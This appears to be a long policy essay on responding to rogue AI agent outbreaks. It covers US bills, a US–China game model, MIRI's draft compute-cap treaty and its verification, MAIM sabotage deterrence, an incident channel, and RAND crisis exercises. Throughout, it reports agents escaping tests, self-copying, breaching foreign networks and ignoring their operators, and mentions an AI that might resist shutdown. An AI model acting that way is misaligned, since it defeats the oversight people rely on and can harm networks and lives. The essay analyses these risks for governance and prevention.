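| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security can order a shutdown if it decides that the agents had left the test | The order stands while the Secretary considers any appeal, or after a refusal | The order still stands, with no expiry; training of a successor can continue |
| FRONTIER Act, section 8 | Commerce can suspend the model's use and development if it foresees damage above $1 billion | The suspension stands; the company has until day 11 to request a hearing | The suspension ends by day 46 unless a final order replaces it |
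| Sanders–Casar pause, still in force | Training and modifying advanced models is already illegal | Investigators can check whether the developer broke the pause | The pause continues until the department has staff and rules |
| Incident reporting | Police must hear within 24 hours only if lives are at risk | Commerce has had its report since about day 3 | Homeland Security has had its report since about day 15 |
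| Deployment corrections | The company stops the agents and restricts any related public model | It can restore service to customers it has vetted | It reviews the failure and changes its plans |

The example is about a thousand times smaller than the disasters many advocates fear. Its $150 million in losses is well above the damage threshold in the Kill Switch Act but far below the one in the FRONTIER Act. Even at this scale, much would depend on the judgement of the Secretary of Commerce, who could justify acting by pointing to a possible spread to other payment companies, or justify not acting by calling the event serious but contained.

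A ready draft is also much less useful than a law in force. If the same outbreak happened in December 2026, officials would have only voluntary guidance, the companies' promises and whatever older laws they could stretch to cover it. Even if Congress passed both House bills on day 7, only their emergency orders would certainly be available by day 30, because CISA would have 90 days to write the rules on shutdown capability and Commerce 180 days to set up the system for receiving reports.

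## How can limits be proposed when a rival might not stop?

The three bills in Congress would bind American developers but not Chinese ones, so an opponent can accept everything advocates say about an outbreak and still vote against the bills. If Congress halts the training of more capable models after American agents do serious damage, and Chinese companies keep going, those companies will have the better systems within months. A rogue Chinese agent could still enter American networks, and the United States would have weaker tools to stop it and less say over any later rules. The halt may also put the United States at a disadvantage for being more open, since an outbreak at an American company tends to reach the press while one in a Chinese laboratory might not.

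The administration reasons this way. Treasury secretary Scott Bessent, who has negotiated with China over AI, said in November that American laboratories had to stay ahead because their lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Pentagon's warning about "unilateral disarmament" rests on the same argument.

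Even people who want a worldwide halt concede much of the objection that a rival might not stop. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years.

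On that estimate, the objection is much weaker against a short pause than against a halt with no end date. A 60-day pause after a serious loss of control, which none of the bills contains, would use up about a third of a six-month lead if China carried on at full speed. The lead may have changed since 2025, and losing a third of it would matter, but the country that paused would still be ahead when the pause ended.

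### A two-country game

A simple game helps show what the objection depends on. Two governments each choose between restraint and racing. The numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. If both choose restraint, each gets 3 points. If one races alone, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2. If either races, there is also some chance that a developer loses control of its AI and causes a disaster that takes 20 points from each country. A 5 percent chance of disaster lowers each country's expected score by 1 point, and a 20 percent chance lowers it by 4.

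| | 5% chance of disaster | 20% chance of disaster | 20% chance, and racing alone is worth 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose restraint | 3 each | 3 each | 3 each |
| One races alone | Racer 4, other −1 | Racer 1, other −4 | Racer 4, other −4 |
| Both race | 1 each | −2 each | −2 each |
| Is mutual restraint stable without inspections? | No | Yes, with enough trust | No |

At a 5 percent chance of disaster, each country does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and get 1 when they could have had 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the situation that opponents of limits have in mind.

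At 20 percent, a government that expects its rival to hold back does better by holding back too, because it gets 3 instead of 1, but one that expects its rival to race still does better by racing. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both stable, and which one occurs depends on whether the governments trust each other to hold back. Restraint is the better choice for a government that thinks its rival is at least 50 percent likely to choose it. That threshold is 2 divided by the expected loss from disaster, so if the expected loss rose from 4 to 10, a 20 percent chance of restraint would be enough.

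An incident can change these payoffs in either direction. If officials conclude from an outbreak that developers can't control their models, they will raise their estimate of the chance of disaster, and mutual restraint may become stable. But they may also conclude that whoever first commands such agents could cripple a rival's networks. The last column of the table shows this case. Racing alone is worth 8 instead of 5, which makes it better than restraint again, even though officials think disaster is four times as likely as before. The July attack on Hugging Face is evidence for both conclusions. Advocates therefore have to show both that the event was dangerous and that the military advantage is smaller than it looks, since an operator may get little use from agents that ignore it.

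Washington and Beijing both have to raise their estimates of the risk. If Washington came to put the chance of disaster at 20 percent while Beijing still put it at 5 percent, Beijing would still gain by racing. If the American government kept the details of a rogue AI incident secret, it would give up its best chance of changing Beijing's estimate.

Inspections help even when trust is low. Suppose a country caught cheating gets only the payoff from a two-country race, because its rival has time to catch up. At a 5 percent chance of disaster, a one-in-three chance of being caught would then cancel the gain from cheating. In the last column, a one-in-six chance would be enough. Imperfect inspections can therefore work if they find cheating early enough for the rival to catch up.

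The game leaves out other countries and assumes that two racers are no more dangerous than one. If a second racer added enough danger, a country would do better to hold back even while its rival raced. Scher and colleagues depart further from the game, because they think that a race to superintelligence has no winner and that the gain from cheating is an illusion. They acknowledge that, as of mid-2025, neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt.

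### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher and his co-authors at MIRI's Technical Governance Team have drafted a full agreement in 15 articles. The United States and China would lead it as the first members of an Executive Council that acts only by consensus. Each country could also veto decisions by the technical body that runs the system day to day.

The agreement would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Many existing models exceed that, so further training of models that predate the agreement would be capped at 10²³ FLOP. For runs above 10²² FLOP, a developer would have to submit its code and data beforehand, use only approved techniques, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission.

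To enforce the caps, governments would have to know where the chips are. The draft measures computing power in units of Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip. Within 120 days, each country would have to place every cluster larger than 16 H100s in a declared, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would be affected. Owners would keep their chips and could keep running existing models on them. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory, which is fairly practical because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips.

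The draft also restricts research that would make general AI systems much more capable or much cheaper to train. Members would first respond to violations with diplomacy and sanctions. As a last resort, a member could sabotage a project by cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb its data centre, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. The attacker would have to publish its reasons and stop once the threat had ended. A country could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters first.

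The draft's clause on inspecting suspected secret sites looks like a serious weakness. An inspection needs consensus on the Executive Council, so China could block one in China, and the United States could block one at home. The draft tries to compensate with other sources of information, including satellites, national intelligence agencies and whistleblowers, who would be offered asylum. Refusing an inspection would also look suspicious. Still, a senator would be right to ask why a suspected country gets a vote. Advocates could amend the clause so that country cannot block the inspection.

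Some critics object that no government would sign. The authors reply that the two countries could begin with joint declarations, hotlines and advance notice of large training runs, and add limits as concern grew. Critics also fear that tracking chips and researchers would help authoritarian governments. The authors accept some of that risk but argue that an unrestrained race is worse, because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. This reply will persuade only readers who think superintelligence is fairly near, since others would be accepting certain surveillance to avert a speculative danger.

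A third objection is that the plan is too weak. Because the chips would survive, a country that broke the agreement could train a dangerous model before others had time to react. The authors considered having the chips destroyed, but decided that the benefits of running existing AI were worth the risk as long as verification works.

### What a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would allow

The arithmetic shows how much depends on finding hidden chips. An H100 performs up to 989 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit number format that the draft uses as its standard. Suppose that 1,000 of them run at 50 percent utilisation, meaning that they achieve half of that maximum:

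1,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.5 ≈ 4.9 × 10¹⁷ operations per second

10²⁴ ÷ (4.9 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 2.0 million seconds, or about 23 days

In a faster 8-bit format at the same utilisation, it would take about 12 days. At 2025 prices the chips would cost roughly $31 million, which any government and many companies could afford. The largest cluster allowed to go unmonitored, 16 H100s, would need about two years even in the 8-bit format. The limit on clusters therefore does much to enforce the limit on training.

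By 2025, developers had already released models trained with more compute than the cap allows. Scher and colleagues cite estimates of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-V3, about 4 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which are three to five times the cap. The leading models of late 2026 probably exceed the cap by more. The cap is also a tenth of the threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill.

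They set it so low because better methods keep reducing the computation needed for a given level of ability, by a factor of about three each year on past trends. After two more years of such progress, a run at the cap could produce a model that would previously have taken 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is more than any of those three models used. This is why they would restrict research as well. A single advance can also save as much computation as about two years of typical progress. By one estimate they cite, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed sevenfold.

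A cap on training does little about existing models. Companies could keep running them, and an outbreak like July's could begin with a model trained before the agreement. The August 2025 paper described running existing models as a smaller problem than training new ones, but warned that this would change as models improved. Advocates who propose the agreement after an outbreak should therefore add rules on how companies test and contain the models they already have.

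### Which verification methods are unproven

The table follows Scher and colleagues' own assessment of what inspectors could find out.

| What inspectors need to know | State of the methods |
|---|---|
| Where the largest data centres are | Feasible; intelligence agencies can probably find sites down to about 10,000 H100s from their size and power use |
| Where small clusters are | Uncertain at 1,000 chips and probably hard below 100, although the agreement covers anything above 16 |
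| Whether a declared site is training a model or only running one | Partly feasible; with 2025 methods, slow connections between chips would prevent large-scale training |
| The same, checked remotely through the chip itself | Unproven; secure mechanisms may take two to five years to develop |
| Whether running models are doing forbidden research | Unknown |
| Whether people are doing forbidden research | Large teams would probably be noticed, but a few people with ordinary hardware might not |

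Arms control offers some encouragement. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses more than 1,400 surveillance cameras to watch nuclear sites, and inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first years of START I, the 1991 treaty that cut American and Soviet nuclear arsenals. Scher and colleagues caution that such precedents show that a measure is politically possible, not that it would work for AI. It is also harder to find out what a chip is computing than to count missiles.

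If inspectors can't tell what chips are doing, the draft requires the owner to switch them off. This fallback suggests that two countries could check a short pause after an incident more easily than a permanent cap. They could list the few sites where their leading companies train new models, shut down the chips used for training, and let inspectors confirm the shutdown. A secret site could still go undetected, but it would gain only about two months.

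### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a way to hold back a rival without trust or a treaty. They expect any state that makes an aggressive bid for sole control of the most powerful AI to face sabotage by its rivals, from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and they think the leading AI powers are already in this situation. In the game, successful sabotage would lower the prize for racing alone, just as timely inspections would.

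The strategy has three parts: deterrence, keeping dangerous AI out of the hands of rogue actors, and using AI to strengthen states' economies and armed forces. The last part makes the strategy awkward for anyone who wants restraint, because an official could cite it after an outbreak to justify a military buildup and offensive cyber programmes. The strategy also doesn't require any limit on how American companies train their models while no rival is threatening to sabotage them.

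Rogue agents also make deterrence by sabotage more dangerous. If American agents escaped from a test and damaged a Chinese data centre, Beijing might reasonably think Washington had ordered the attack. A real saboteur could also claim its agents had escaped. Agents already cross borders by accident. Australia has said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

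Other critics doubt MAIM's premise. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, note that researchers disagree widely about how likely a preventive attack is, with Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end. They also cite work that questions whether AI could give one country lasting dominance, since that country would need almost complete protection against nuclear retaliation. A defender of MAIM could answer that deterrence depends on what governments fear, and that they may fear dominance even if it's impossible.

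MIRI's draft and *Superintelligence Strategy* have different aims, but both resort to sabotage or air strikes if everything else fails. The draft first sets a numerical limit and provides for inspections and a procedure for disputes, so a country would know what provokes an attack. Under MAIM, the deterrence regime described in *Superintelligence Strategy*, each side has to guess how far its rival will let it go.

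### A promise not to use the advantage

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not threaten their survival, even if AI made that easy. They use the word "restraint" for this, not for limits on development. They want to make a preventive war less likely. They also note that frightened governments might develop AI more recklessly to keep up.

In the game, a believable promise of this kind would raise the payoff for the country left behind. If that payoff before any disaster were 1 instead of 0, the trust needed for mutual restraint at a 20 percent chance of disaster would fall from one half to one third.

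A promise to accept limits is hard to make credible. A government can try to bind itself, for example with a public commitment that would damage its reputation if broken. But a country that gained overwhelming power might no longer care about its reputation, and American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary. In what Patell and Guest call the power shift problem, penalties that look large today may be trivial compared with what the country could gain later. They also describe a type shift problem, in which the people in charge, or their aims, may change, so even a sincere promise by one president is weak evidence of what the next will do.

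They therefore also discuss "foreclosure guarantees," which would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to use the advantage in this way. Some of these depend on technology that doesn't exist yet. They concede that the measures would probably not completely reassure a rival that is sure the United States will gain dominance and intends to abuse it. In practice, rivals are likely to be unsure whether dominance is possible, whether the United States will achieve it, and what Washington would do with it, so a modest increase in confidence might be enough to prevent an attack.

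Some may object that companies, not the government, are building the most powerful AI. Patell and Guest reply that the government already buys AI from those companies, and that foreign officials may see the companies as part of the state. Chinese military researchers saw AlphaGo, a Go-playing system made by the private company DeepMind, in this way. Patell and Guest also answer the complaint that reassurance is a concession to an enemy by arguing that the United States benefits if it avoids a war. At times during the Cold War, it designed its nuclear forces for stability even though other designs might have been better for winning.

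The main drawback for advocates of limits is that no presidential promise can bind an agent that its own developer can't control. But they can use the idea of a costly signal. A government bent on dominance would be reluctant to give up two months of its lead, so if the United States paused training after an outbreak, Beijing would have some evidence that Washington did not want to dominate it. The type shift problem would still weaken that evidence.

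### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China have begun to talk about warnings, but not about limits. Their first official meeting on AI took place in Geneva in May 2024, according to 24 Chasa's *Пекин и Вашингтон проведоха среща по въпросите на ИИ в Женева*. Later that year, Xi Jinping and President Biden agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons. Little more happened until May 2026, when Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start a regular dialogue, as TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reported.

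At their next summit, which ended in Washington on September 25, the two leaders agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents and a further round of talks by November. The American side calls these talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) pointed out that the White House hadn't said when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would disclose. Bessent has suggested that the talks could cover autonomous agents that nobody can control, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. That would put rogue AI on both governments' agenda.

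In a November speech, Bessent said the countries were setting up the channel and expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement.

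That agreement is weak. It appears in no written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and it does not define "major". The US Army could probably keep its programme for self-copying agents, since a human would give the order to release them. In the same week, the Commerce Department tightened its controls on China's access to advanced chips. Public reports do not make clear whether the talks promised for November took place.

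The two governments also want different things from any wider agreement. China wants the United Nations to have a central role, while Trump has declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the September summit may have achieved close to the most the relationship allows at present. He thought cooperation was harder because China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up. He still thought talking could help both governments understand the risks.

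### What advocates could have ready for the channel

The channel lacks rules, so advocates can propose some before the next incident. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that each government would need to make its own companies report serious incidents before it could warn the other. The reporting duty in the FRONTIER Act would meet that need on the American side, which gives its sponsors an argument for it that doesn't depend on slowing American companies down.

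The governments then need to agree on when to send a warning. Triolo suggested that an agent's unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. A break-in at a Chinese company by agents like those in July would meet Triolo's trigger but might not meet Chan's. The lower trigger seems better for advocates, because officials would get practice on small cases and be less likely to mistake an escaped agent for an attack. But more warnings would reveal more about each country's laboratories, and Triolo thinks the channel will last only if both sides can protect sensitive information.

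A one-page form could deal with much of that problem. It might ask for:

- the time of the escape and the networks in the other country that the agents reached
- whether the agents are still running, and whether they have copied themselves or their weights
- technical details that would help the other country's operators block them
- a statement of whether any government ordered the action
- what the developer has shut down so far

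It would leave out model weights, training methods and the details of any security flaw that nobody had yet fixed.

A warning system on its own would not limit anything, just as the conventions that followed Chernobyl did not. Advocates could attach a draft agreement for a reciprocal pause. After an incident above a higher threshold, such as one that shut down a hospital or a payment network, both countries would stop training more capable models for 60 days at an agreed list of sites. An American bill could impose an American pause without waiting for a treaty. The pause would begin at once and would continue after 60 days only if the president certified that China had adopted a comparable limit. Critics would certainly attack the bill for giving Beijing some influence over how long the American limit lasted, but they could no longer say that the United States had stopped indefinitely while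 China carried on.

Advocates could also pay for verification trials. MIRI's team recommends research on chips that can report what they are doing, and pilot projects that use satellite data and public information to locate data centres. American and Chinese engineers could test some methods together at one site and publish how often an inspector missed a hidden training run. Without these figures, neither government can know whether it would catch a rival in time.

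Trump and Xi are expected to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. They are unlikely to negotiate a training cap there, but they could approve a notification form if their officials had one ready.

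## Should safety groups work with security agencies?

The United States could usefully warn China about escaped agents only if American officials knew what the agents had done, and they would learn much of this through security agencies. After a serious outbreak, these agencies would look for whoever was responsible, hold the classified evidence about any foreign involvement, and brief the president before the public heard much. The director of national intelligence already heads the Super Intelligence Force, and the NSA and CISA helped write the October guidance on control incidents.

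If safety groups avoid security agencies, the first explanation of a rogue AI incident will be left to people who may see AI mainly as a weapon or a target. But groups that work with these agencies may learn things they can't repeat, and may help persuade the agencies to acquire the technology the groups want to limit. The evidence so far favours working with civilian agencies on published terms, and being much more careful with agencies that break into foreign networks.

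### What the agencies do

The five government bodies that matter most have very different jobs. The last column of the table is inferred from each body's job and is not its stated policy.

| Body | Main job | Likely interest after an outbreak |
|---|---|---|
| CISA, in the Department of Homeland Security | Helping to protect civilian government networks and critical infrastructure | Removing the agents and fixing the flaws they used |
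| National Security Agency (NSA), in the Pentagon | Collecting foreign signals intelligence and protecting sensitive government systems | Finding out who was behind the event, and whether the same methods work on foreign networks |
| Cyber Command, in the Pentagon | Military operations in cyberspace | Disrupting the agents, or a state that sent them |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department | Testing AI models and developing standards | Explaining what the model did and what else it could do |
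| AI Security Institute, in Britain's science department | Researching and testing advanced AI | The same, and advising ministers |

None of the five has a general power to stop a company from training a model. Only CAISI and the British institute focus mainly on how AI models behave, so they are the most likely to ask why a developer lost control.

The agencies also have unequal access to the models. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to more than 40 companies and organisations instead of releasing it publicly. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the recipients did not include CISA, which helps defend hospitals and power companies, although an Anthropic official said the company had briefed the agency on what the model could do. CAISI was reportedly testing Mythos, and the NSA, which spies on foreign networks, was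 using it. Advocates who want civilians to lead the response to an outbreak therefore can't assume that civilian agencies are equipped to do it.

### What a safety group could gain

The most obvious benefit of working with security agencies is getting facts early. If officials suspect a foreign government, they may prepare a military response within days, so evidence that nobody ordered the attack matters much more in the first week than in the second month. But in July 2026 the best evidence was in OpenAI's logs, and outside investigators saw it because the company let them. An essay in War on the Rocks, a national security magazine, says OpenAI supplied much of the data they relied on. OpenAI also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*. Security agencies would know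 more than the developer if AI agents reached foreign military networks, or if nobody admitted to having made them. For an incident like July's, a legal right to see the developer's logs would help a safety group more than a contact at the NSA.

Credibility may be a better reason to engage. In crisis exercises that RAND, an American research organisation, ran with senior European officials, the players had no reliable way to assess a dangerous model themselves and had to depend on the developer's assessment (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*). Independent evaluators can provide another assessment, but a minister in a crisis is more likely to call someone the ministry has worked with before. Hodgson, Horton and Malone (2025), in *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus*, recommend that governments widen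 their pool of AI experts and keep practising for such crises.

A group with access could also present leaders with a non-military option. Staff prepare the choices that a president's advisers discuss, and a pause on training is unlikely to be among them unless somebody has worked out how it would operate. Advocates would need to explain the pause in terms that matter to security officials, for example by saying that an army can't rely on AI agents that ignore instructions.

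Some people close to AI safety already favour this kind of work. When Britain gave its AI institute a security focus, the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, welcomed a "deepening partnership with the national security community". Several AI safety funders, including Open Philanthropy, Longview and Jaan Tallinn, gave money to the RAND centre that runs rogue AI exercises for American officials. RAND says donors have no influence over its findings.

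### What it could lose

The most obvious drawback is secrecy. Advisers with security clearances can't publish what they learn, and may have to stay silent while officials mislead the public. A safety group could easily end up like the scientists who opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949, who could advise the government but had no way to bring outside pressure on it.

A group can also come to depend on a security agency for access, and may soften its criticism to keep it. An essay in *War on the Rocks* warns that AI companies could decide how much restraint is enough because they hold the models and the incident data, which it calls "performative restraint". A security agency that controlled the evidence could likewise make that decision for an outside adviser. However, the essay urges defence ministries to act before swarms of AI agents enter their chains of command, and doesn't conclude that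 everyone should avoid the military.

The most serious danger for advocates of restraint is that officials will hear a warning as a reason to acquire the technology. Einstein and Szilard asked for a weapon, but a group that asks for limits can get the same response. In March 2025, Jim Mitre of RAND told a Senate armed services subcommittee about five security problems that very capable AI might create. The first was that one country might suddenly gain a decisive "wonder weapon" (Mitre, 2025, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*). He also told the subcommittee about an AI that could "break out of the box" and perhaps resist being turned off (The Washington Times, 2025). A senator could leave that hearing wanting tighter control over AI, or wanting to get the weapon first. Even *Superintelligence Strategy*, whose lead author works on AI safety, recommends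 using AI to strengthen the armed forces.

A defender of engagement can answer that the agencies will learn about these capabilities anyway. Anthropic announced what Mythos could do, so silence from a safety group would have changed little. Engagement is riskier when a group has found something the agency doesn't know, such as a new way to make agents cooperate in an attack. The group can reduce that risk by describing how the developer lost control and leaving out how to reproduce the attack, but some risk remains because even a bare account of the failure shows what the agents can do.

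Working with security agencies could also weaken public trust in a safety group. People who oppose surveillance or autonomous weapons may stop believing a group that advises the agencies responsible for them. The group could then lose potential allies in getting a bill through Congress. It would also find it harder to say it speaks for the public interest if it couldn't describe its own work.

### Britain's renamed institute

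Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023 to study everything from bias and misinformation to what Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, called "the most extreme risks of all". On February 14, 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told the Munich Security Conference that it would become the AI Security Institute. Kyle said its work "won't change", according to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. In a written statement to Parliament, he said the new name reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on".

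The institute did change in some ways. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which Kyle left to other parts of his department, and it gained a team on criminal misuse to work with the Home Office on problems such as AI-made images of child sexual abuse. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) also described close work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre. He told the institute to lead in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". But he kept the subject most relevant here, writing that Britain had to consider dangers from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them.

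Critics objected mainly that the institute had dropped problems like bias. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, said there was a "real risk" that neglecting such problems would turn the public against AI. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking organisation Full Fact called the change a "disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations", as The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported. He argued that the public needs transparency as well as security to have confidence in AI. The renaming hurt even advocates who care only about rogue AI, because it alienated people they would want on their side when they ask a legislature for limits.

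The institute still warned about loss of control after it was renamed. On November 29, 2026, its two directors wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham (de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They believed, though with high uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people learned to oversee it. They also said they had no reliable evidence that present safety methods would work for much stronger systems. Burnham quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day and said he wanted a G20 agreement on AI in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. His office published the letter the same day.

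This is encouraging for supporters of engagement, because an institute with security partners brought safety advocates' central concern to the head of government, and the public could read what its directors had written. But the AI Security Institute is a research directorate of the science department, not an intelligence agency, so the case is weak evidence of what happens to people who advise the NSA. We also cannot know what the directors would have written under the institute's old name.

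The institute's influence hasn't led to binding limits either. In October, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, set out measures meant mostly to strengthen defences. The government had fixed more than 1,000 potential weaknesses in its own systems and was considering stronger protection for hospitals and utilities, according to Tech.eu's *AI minister calls on AI frontier labs to ramp up safety* (2026). Narayan planned to use advanced AI for defence and expected new rules on reporting AI incidents. He urged companies not to release systems they couldn't control, but didn't order them to comply. The National Cyber Security Centre and the institute, both of which safety groups could approach, were working on how Britain should respond to incidents involving AI agents.

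Britain's experience also shows how easily testers can lose access to models. The institute tests models before release under voluntary agreements with developers, and nearly all of the leading developers are American. In September, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British testers until the United States had reviewed them. By October 12, the institute was testing the latest generation again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. "When you're reliant on someone else's technology, you have to be clear-eyed," Narayan said in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. A small nonprofit would be at least as vulnerable as a national government to such a request from Washington.

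### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier that sets conditions can end up in a dispute with the military, as Anthropic did with the Pentagon. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic's Claude models to be available for "all lawful uses". Dario Amodei refused without assurances that the military wouldn't use them for domestic surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The company had started with 25 pages of restrictions and reduced them to these two, according to New York Times reporting retold by Hindustan Times.

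The negotiations failed. At the end of February 2026, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that allows the Pentagon to bar its contractors from using Anthropic's products in their Pentagon work. He made the formal determination on March 3.

Yet the armed forces still found the company's models useful. Central Command used Claude, through the Maven targeting system, to help generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the American campaign against Iran, according to Kane and Chaudhry (*AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, 2026). In April, two unnamed sources told Axios that the NSA was using Mythos Preview, though Reuters could not immediately verify this (*National Security Agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports*, 2026). In June, the Financial Times reported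 that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA to support offensive cyber operations, according to Tom's Hardware (*NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*).

After a company said that its model, Mythos, was too dangerous to release, the NSA responded by finding uses for it, testing it for defence and offence at the same time. Officials said the agency was looking for weaknesses in American military networks and in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. They argued that without the model it would be much harder to find and fix flaws in American systems. A recently departed official compared giving it up to "unilateral disarmament", the same phrase the Pentagon's Cameron Stanley later used against a slowdown. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, had meanwhile called models like Mythos "cyber weapons" and urged their makers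 to be careful, according to Stassis (2026) in *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*.

The ban was hard to carry out. In mid-July, the Air Force told large contractors to remove Anthropic's products from weapons and control systems by September 1. About a month later, it told them they didn't have to do so immediately.

Two courts then reached different results under different laws. In August, a federal court in California ruled that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly. On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation. It relied partly on Claude's refusal to help researchers at one agency with their questions and on Anthropic's objection that a possible operation would break its terms of use. The court did not require proof that Anthropic meant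 harm, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Anthropic has challenged the ruling, and the case was still open in mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

The second ruling matters to anyone who hopes to attach safety conditions to military work, because a model's refusal, which its developer may regard as a safeguard, can count as proof that the model is unreliable. In October, 17 former security officials asked the court to reconsider, including Avril Haines, a former director of national intelligence, and two former national security advisers, Jake Sullivan and Susan Rice. They wrote that no company could keep a promise of safety if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" could lead to such a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security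 Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Safety groups can find allies among people with security careers, although these officials had already left government. They also complained that the government could lose access to Mythos because of the ban, so they were defending both the safeguards and the military's use of the model.

Anthropic's warnings about AI also helped its opponents. In November, a Trump-aligned think tank cited the company's statements about the threat from frontier models in urging the court to leave the ruling in place, according to Foretek (2026), *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*.

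Unlike Anthropic, a safety group has no model to withhold and no contracts to lose, so it has less leverage over an agency but is harder to punish. But the Pentagon could partly replace even Anthropic. On May 1, it increased the number of frontier AI suppliers cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight. One supplier's conditions are weak if competitors will work without them, which is a reason to ask Congress to set the limits instead.

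Kane and Chaudhry describe an opening for safety groups to help the military test its AI. A presidential memorandum of June 5 said that military AI should be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", but it assigned no office or money to ensure this. It also told the armed forces to deploy new models within a month. Help from safety evaluators might prevent a terrible accident. But Kane and Chaudhry want better testing partly because soldiers won't use systems they don't trust, so evaluators who did the job well could also speed up a military buildup.

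### How officials respond to a rogue AI in exercises

RAND has tested how officials might respond to a rogue AI outbreak in a series of exercises called "Day After AGI". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called "Robot Insurgency", held over two months from spring 2025.

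Each run lasted two hours and required no preparation. Players took the roles of the cabinet-level officials who advise the president on national security, and a facilitator played the national security adviser. Current and former American officials filled 17 of the 50 places, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the rest. One run had a single official among its 12 players, while in another all 11 players were current or former officials.

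In the first of two turns, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. A week later in the story, the players learn that AI agents acted on their own. The agents do not communicate, and they have spread through computer systems worldwide and started to take over factories.

The players' choices depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, such as around Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to cooperate rapidly with China to lock down networks. They recognised that they could hardly mobilise against China while working closely with it, so they wanted a way to identify the attacker quickly. Some measures made sense in either case, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating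 data centres that the attack might have compromised.

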